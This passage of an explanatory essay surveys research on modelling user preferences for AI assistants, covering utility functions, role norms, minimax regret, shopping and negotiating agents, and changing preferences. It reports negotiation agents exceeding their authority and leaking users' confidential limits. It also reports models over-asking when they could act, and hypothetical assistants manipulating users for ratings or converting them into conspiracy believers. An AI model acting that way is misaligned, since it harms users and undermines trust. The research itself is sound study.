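| Train for an interview | Fast train costs £30 more and saves an hour | An hour is worth £50 | Fast train |
| Emigration | Staying is better for freedom, moving for security | No ranking | Leave the choice to Ines |

For the trains, this amounts to a utility function whose weights depend on the purpose of the trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single numerical score is often fine for narrow tasks like shopping and travel planning, where people know how they want to trade price against quality or time against comfort. The model has an advantage over an additive function in the third row, where the additive function would have to produce a ranking. The model is also easier to maintain. If Ines gets a pay rise, the designer can ask her again what an hour is worth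 without changing how the program scores the trains.

The evaluation stage can be much harder than reading a price. A program judging whether an action was helpful has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. To judge whether a research paper is novel, it has to compare the paper with everything already known in the field. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply approximate versions of such concepts within a more structured model of how the person decides. They don't claim that people go through all three stages for every decision. A commuter who has settled on a train may take it out of habit, although her values still explain why the habit suits her.

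### Answering to the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that a program's final standard should be the norms appropriate to its role, not preferences. Suppose someone would like an assistant to book tables at three restaurants for Saturday so that he can pick one at the last minute and not turn up at the others. A program that aims only to satisfy his preferences will do this, but one that follows the norms of a good assistant will refuse, because the restaurants would lose money and other diners would miss out on tables. It still needs his preferences to choose among the options that the norms allow.

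One of their arguments is that people's preferences can be incomplete, change over time or be unacceptable to others, so something besides preferences has to determine what the program does. Another is that developers already train chatbots this way, whatever they call it. The people who compare replies usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy, so their answers are evidence about a standard. This is a fair description of much of the training, but it means a norm-based program still has the problems of elicitation. If raters contradict themselves or overlook a priority that applies to the whole pattern of decisions, the program will learn the wrong standard.

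The hardest objection is that someone has to choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and they reject simple majority voting. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, so they suggest giving copyright holders a veto. For harmful content, they suggest giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer from it. These proposals are sensible, but each is itself a norm about whose views should count, and people will disagree about that too. The company that builds the restaurant assistant also has a strong interest in the outcome, and it controls the program.

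Following a society's existing norms wouldn't solve this, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many are oppressive. If people in Martin's town expect daughters to look after elderly parents, a care-planning program that followed local custom would assign the work to his sister, who has done all of it so far. A designer should store norms separately from the user's preferences and record who set each norm, so that people can see and challenge them.

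### Could a utility function do all this?

A defender of utility functions can reply that none of these structures is needed. As with the last apple, the designer can describe outcomes in more detail, so that breaking a promise, dropping an adopted plan or getting a table by breaking a norm has a utility of its own. Gaps in the ranking would then be the only thing a utility function couldn't represent.

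This is largely correct, but it leaves open how a program could store such a function. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, assumes that at least 150 simple features of the world matter to a person. By his count, a ranking of their combinations would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. A program that stores a number for each feature and normally adds the numbers up needs only about 300 entries, plus separate ones for exceptions. For example, someone may like vanilla ice cream but value it much less straight after a dill pickle. This supports the use of numerical utilities, since a bare ranking contains no values to add.

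The same calculation shows why a program needs goals. It can't score every possible sequence of actions, so it has to concentrate on plans that would achieve something worthwhile. Pollock therefore uses values first to select goals, and then to compare plans for achieving them, including the plans' side effects. Wellman and Doyle reach a similar compromise in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. They argue that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions, but that utilities lack many of the computational advantages of goals. They therefore define goals in terms of preferences, and find that this definition justifies some of the usual ways planning programs handle goals but not others.

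A designer can keep a utility function for making trade-offs and add goals, intentions or reasons where they save work. However, each addition can introduce mistakes. A program that labels the effects of 20 actions on ten values needs 200 labels. If each label has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 2%. With two actions there are 20 labels, and the chance is about 67%. Extra structure is worth adding only if it improves the program's decisions more than these mistakes harm them.

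### Do stored reasons improve predictions?

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the best evidence that reasons can help. It starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume she wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet. But a standard preference model, which may describe each option with thousands of numbers, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

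Their method takes the common sense from a language model:

1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses these reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and a program turns the comparisons into scores.
4. The program works out how to calculate each score from the 4,096 numbers that represent an option's text.
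5. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to a person's choices, using only the scores.

With ten dimensions, the program has to learn ten weights instead of 4,096. If someone makes 30 choices, a vast number of ways to set the 4,096 weights will fit those choices equally well, and most will predict her next choice badly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. In both, the dimensions based on reasons predicted new choices significantly better than randomly chosen dimensions. Some participants could correct what the program had inferred about them, for example by changing "love" to "indifferent". These corrections could improve the predictions further and consistently made participants more likely to endorse the results.

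Random dimensions are a fairly weak baseline, so this doesn't show that the method beats every good preference model. A language model supplied the reasons, and participants' own views entered only through their corrections. Most importantly, the final model is still a weighted sum, so the experiments support using reasons to choose the features of a utility function, a much smaller change than replacing the function with arguments or plans. The dimensions also leave out most of the differences between options. They captured roughly 14–17% of the variation for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6% for chatbot replies. Wojtowicz and colleagues used ten dimensions in each case except wine, which needed 15.

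Other results are less favourable to storing reasons. In the heart-transplant study, language models that read people's explanations predicted their choices no better than an additive function. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) studied choices in economic games and found that a utility model with more parameters for social motives was worth the added complexity. This study recovered people's values from their choices alone.

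Asking directly for a ranking of values can also mislead. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two chatbots' stated rankings of their values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the stated rankings did not usefully predict the choices. Both are older models, and people may know their own values better than chatbots do. Still, a designer who asks users to rank their values should check the answers against some real choices before relying on them.

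In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, people chose between two actions or two films at a time, so the results don't show whether storing an intention or a promise helps. A direct test would compare two programs that store Martin's ranking, only one of which also stores his promise and who can release him from it. While the promise stands, both will predict that he retires, but only the second has the information to justify changing its prediction when his sister releases him.

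Stored values need a similar test, with choices that separate a value from the features that usually accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses such choices, pairing a value with a superficial feature in each option. Suppose someone has always picked long, moving films over short, shallow ones. Her past choices fit a love of emotional depth and a love of long films equally well. A program that has stored "emotional depth" as her reason should predict that she will choose a short, moving film over a long, shallow one, and her choice will show whether it stored the right reason.

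## Acting on a preference model that is incomplete or changing

Programs usually have to act before their preference models are complete. This often does no harm, because the missing answers wouldn't change the choice. To check, a program can consider every completion of the model, meaning every way of filling its gaps that fits what the person has said. An option is possibly best if it comes top under at least one completion, and necessarily best if it comes top under all of them. If the program finds a necessarily best option, it can choose it without asking anything else.

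### Which hotel to book

Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel for a traveller who cares about price and location. Based on her earlier answers, the weight she gives price, w, is between 0.4 and 0.9, and the weight on location is 1 − w.

| Hotel | Price score | Location score | Utility if w is 0.4 | Utility if w is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Harbour | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

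The Garden is better if

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 4/7, or about 0.57. Both hotels are possibly best, and neither is necessarily best.

If the assistant has to book at once, it can pick the hotel with the smaller maximum regret, which is the Garden. If it books the Garden, the traveller loses most when w is 0.4, where the Harbour would have been better by 0.12. If it books the Harbour, she loses most when w is 0.9, where the Garden would have been better by 0.23.

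Asking her to compare the two hotels would show which side of 4/7 her weight is on, so the assistant would know which to book and she would avoid a possible loss of 0.12. But if every weight in the range is equally likely, there is a 34% chance that she prefers the Harbour, and the question is worth about 0.02 on average. If answering is more trouble to her than that, the assistant should book the Garden without asking. Asking whether w is above 0.8 would not change the booking, because the Garden has the smaller maximum regret whatever she says. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on searching large sets of options, gives a rule for when to stop asking, which is when the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the program stops only when it has found a necessarily best option.

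Minimax regret can also choose an option that isn't even possibly best. Suppose we add a third hotel, the Mill, which scores 0.66 on price and 0.47 on location. At every weight, at least one of the other two beats it, but never by more than 0.109, so the Mill now has the smallest maximum regret. The rule selects it because the rule is pessimistic. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes maximum regret as the loss if an adversary could choose the user's utility function. If all weights are equally likely, the Mill's average score for her is 0.594 and the Garden's is 0.625, so choosing the Mill reduces her worst-case loss but lowers her average score.

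The safer choice also depends on what else is available. Suppose the third hotel is instead the Plaza, with 0.4 on price and 1.0 on location. If w is 0.4, the Plaza is worth 0.76, and the Garden's maximum regret rises to 0.26. The Harbour's stays at 0.23 and the Plaza's is 0.29, so the assistant switches from the Garden to the Harbour. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate of the weights still applies when the options change, but a limit on regret generally doesn't. An assistant that will book many trips for her should therefore learn more about w than today's booking requires.

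These methods assume that the person has a weight to discover. Ines may not have one, since she couldn't rank staying in a democracy against moving to a richer country without political freedom. If she doesn't, a program that minimised her maximum regret would choose her country using weights that aren't hers.

### Asking, loosening and acting

Chatbots now have to make such judgments without anyone calculating the regrets for them. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify when missing information matters. The tasks were allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing a shared flat and matching two groups of people. A model had to act, ask about a preference, ask which rule the group wanted to use, or relax an impossible request by proposing the smallest permitted change.

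Tasks came in pairs that looked alike but needed different responses. In one example, four residents rank four flats:

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Flat 4 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |
| R2 | Flat 4 | Flat 2 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |
| R3 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 |
| R4 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |

The "fairest" rule picks the flat whose lowest ranking by any resident is highest. That is flat 1, which nobody puts last. The researchers then varied what the model knew:

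| What changes | Right response |
|---|---|
| R1's order of flats 1 and 3 is missing | Act: flat 1 wins either way |
| R1's order of flats 1 and 2 is missing | Ask R1: flat 1 or flat 2 wins, depending on the answer |
| The rule may be the lowest total of ranks or the most first places | Act: both rules pick flat 4 |
| The rule may also be the fairest one | Ask which rule to use |
| Rent can be at most 10,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes | Act: only flat 3 qualifies |
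| Rent can be at most 7,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes | Relax: no flat qualifies |

In the last row, asking the residents more about their tastes wouldn't help. They have to either raise the rent limit to 10,000 and take flat 3, or accept a 52-minute commute and take flat 4. Either change passes the test, but a real assistant should ask which limit they would rather loosen.

Each model answered 4,320 tasks, and acting was right in half of them. The table gives the results for three of the four models:

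| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both correct | Wrong when it should act | Wrong when it should ask or relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

The fourth model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, got 83.5% of decisions and 70.4% of pairs right. The main weakness of the three stronger models was intervening when they already had enough information to act.

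A stricter score, which also checked the proposed action, question or repair, was 31–51%. Most of that gap came from unclear instructions about the answer format. GPT-6-Astra correctly decided to relax in all 720 impossible tasks, but failed the stricter check every time because it left out a field that the prompt hadn't clearly specified. When the prompt spelled out the format, strict scores for the three models in the table rose to 87–96%.

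Also asking for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, helped more. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 85.7% of pairs with the original prompt, 89.2% with a clear format and 95.2% when evidence was requested as well. The other two models improved similarly. A designer can use the same method by having an assistant list the best action under each possible preference before it decides whether to ask.

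These tasks are better specified than real requests, because each identifies the missing information and how to judge the result. They also require the assistant to ask a question whenever the possibilities call for different responses, even if a wrong guess would do almost no harm. A regret tolerance would let the assistant skip those questions.

### Agents that buy and bargain

An assistant that spends money for its user has to fill many small gaps in its information about what the user wants on its own. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they would buy and how they wanted to bargain. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded real belongings without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants on average rated the deals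 as fair. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but had no information that he didn't need a second snowboard, so it bought him one identical to the one he already owned.

In two of the four parallel markets, each agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, so their satisfaction may not be typical. Even so, satisfaction seems to be poor evidence that an agent represented someone well.

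Project Deal couldn't compare the agents' trades with what their owners would have done. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made that comparison with lotteries. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different information:

| What the agent knew | Choices matched |
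|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Most of the agreement came from choices the agent could predict without knowing anything about the person. Her instructions added six points and her earlier choices nine. Just two difficult choices did as well as her instructions. Since Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, words can convey these preferences, but people struggle to find the right ones. They also didn't know which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, not significantly more than chance. A designer could ask for a few test choices, show the user a description based on them, and let her correct it.

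An agent's existing biases can also persist despite instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured what influenced a shopping agent's purchases. Telling the agent to ignore where products appeared on the page reduced the estimated effect of top-row placement by only about a third, from 0.66 to 0.42. When the agent was also told to prioritize price, the effect of price more than tripled, but the effect of customer ratings fell by three quarters. Someone who only meant "don't overspend" could easily end up with a cheap, badly reviewed product.

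Negotiation adds limits that the agent must keep and often shouldn't reveal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, bills and second-hand sales. Each simulated user set a limit the agent must never exceed and a range of offers it could accept only after asking. Some users tightened the limit partway through. A negotiation counted as faithful if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

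The best model managed this 75% of the time and the worst 6%, while a simple rule-based program managed 92%. Of all the agreements reached, 48% broke at least one duty. Most models usually kept to the limit but were much worse at keeping it secret. When one added sentence revealed the limit, the rule-based program lost everything it had gained by bargaining, because the other side then offered exactly that limit. After users tightened their limits, 13% of agreements met the old limit but not the new one. These models were fairly small and used little or no extended reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. But in May 2026, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found that leading models also often accepted poor deals or meeting times for their users. Explicit instructions to act in the user's interest helped but weren't enough.

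Code can enforce some of these limits more reliably than a prompt. When Liu added a check on one model's binding actions, the check removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It had no effect on leaks, because it didn't read the agent's messages.

### Alice in January and June

A user who tightens her limit tells the agent that something has changed, but preferences can also change without any announcement, sometimes because of the program meant to serve them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. If the traveller books the Garden because her assistant suggested it, she may develop a taste for cheap hotels, which the assistant then records as her own preference. Questions can have a similar effect, since people often form a preference while answering.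 Social media feeds can influence whole populations. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Suppose the first request came in January and the second in June. Whether the assistant should comply depends partly on why she changed her mind:

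| Kind of change | What happened to Alice | A question that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | She thought it over and decided that her rule was too strict | Does she stand by the change when reminded of her reasons in January? |
| Learning | Tests showed that her diet wasn't causing the problem | Would she change back if the tests were wrong? |
| Adaptation to poor options | The only shop nearby with fresh food closed, and she stopped wanting any | Would the wish return if the shop reopened? |
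| Manipulation | The assistant played down her health worries because contented users give it higher ratings | Would she object if she knew how the change came about? |

Alice's order is the same in every row, so order histories can't distinguish these cases. The designer also needs a record of what she was told, what was available to her and what the assistant said. The categories can overlap. If her assistant told her something true but chose it for its soothing effect, that would be partly learning and partly manipulation.

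Preferences can change for the worse without the program causing it, and leaving them alone is sometimes wrong. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and care. If Martin's sister says she prefers to look after their father herself, she may have adapted to a family that never offered her an alternative. A care-planning program shouldn't overrule her for that reason, but it can offer the alternative and ask again.

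### Whose preferences count

The goal of satisfying someone's preference is ambiguous if, like Alice, they have different preferences in January and June. To show how much this matters, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function in a planning problem change over time, partly in response to the program's actions. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe in them. Showing him one makes him a believer and has a reward of -100 by his present standards. Each one after that has a reward of 100 by his new standards.

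Suppose a program adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, and leaving him alone scores 0. Showing him two conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and showing him three scores 100. Over three or more steps, the program scores highest by converting Bob into someone who likes conspiracy theories. This happens because it counts the new Bob's satisfaction equally with the old Bob's, even though nobody gave it the goal of spreading conspiracy theories.

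Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Standard | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
| What she wants at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It permits any change that she ends up endorsing |
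| What she wants at the start | The program seems to gain nothing by changing her | It can hold her to views that she would have outgrown |
| What she would have wanted at each moment without the program | It allows her views to develop naturally | It gives up on helping her improve on that development, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| What she wants at each moment, on condition that the program doesn't alter how her preferences develop | It rules out influence | It may leave the program with almost nothing to do |
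| What she wants now, looking only one step ahead | The program can't plan a long campaign to change her | It weakens the program, and some influence works in one step |
| What she would want under privileged conditions, such as without bias or error | It discounts her mistakes | Somebody has to decide what those conditions are |
| Every preference she could come to have, acting only if none of them would rather the program did nothing | It harms no version of her | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

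Serving a person's starting preferences can harm them, even though it looks like the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A program that serves his starting preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the program learns what he wants, it will work to keep him a believer.

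A program that looks only one step ahead avoids some harms but misses others. It won't convert Bob, because it counts only the first loss of 100. But it will show clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which later makes them distrust the recommendations. Planning far ahead also has a problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a one-way change would make someone permanently easier to please on average, a program that plans far enough ahead and counts her satisfaction at each moment will bring it about. Suppose the change causes an initial loss of 1,000 and then a gain of 1 each day. The gains make up for the loss after 1,000 days, so a program that plans far enough beyond that will make the change whether or not she would have agreed to it.

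Informed preferences are the most attractive of the eight for Alice, because she should presumably have her burger if she knows the facts and still wants it. But information doesn't settle every case, since Derek could know exactly how unhappy poetry would make him and still want to write. The program would also have to estimate what an informed Alice would choose, and it could easily substitute what her doctor would prefer.

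Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct standard, and point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. This is more encouraging for assistants that know their users well and can ask them questions than for a feed with a billion users and an owner who profits from their attention.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* takes a different approach, and limits how a program may change people while it pursues an estimate of their well-being. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits:

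- Inner coherence: it shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

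The limits work better together than alone. If the assistant soothed Alice's justified worries, she might look back contentedly in June. The manipulation would then pass the test of reflective endorsement but fail that of epistemic integrity, because she would underestimate a real danger. Keeping options open also helps when the preference model is incomplete. For example, an assistant that doesn't know whether the traveller prefers the Garden or the Harbour can book a room with free cancellation.

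Bounded influence is hard to define. The proposal compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the program at each step, and limits both the gap at any one step and the sum of all the gaps. Suppose a feed has an even chance of raising or lowering a user's support for a policy by 0.3. Her support doesn't change on average, so the feed stays within the limits even though it is certain to change her support a lot. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the ways her preferences might develop, not just the average. Adding up the gaps causes another problem, because a lasting change counts again at every step. If lessons give someone a permanent taste for French films, a change of 0.05, the program reaches a total limit of 1 after 20 steps, even if she is delighted.

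Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, how strict each limit should be and what to use as the baseline. They also acknowledge that comparing a person with how she would be without the program is the wrong test when she was already heading for harm, as with addiction. A program that helps someone stop gambling, for example, should change what she wants.

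They argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems right. A hotel assistant used twice a year can serve the traveller's current preferences, as long as it checks them before each booking. An assistant that talks to Alice every day needs an agreed way to handle her changes of mind. It could ask her in January what it should do if she wants a burger in June. She might ask it to refuse, remind her of her reasons, or make her wait a day. Her January decision would still have some authority over what she wants in June, so the agreement should include an expiry date and a way for her to cancel it.
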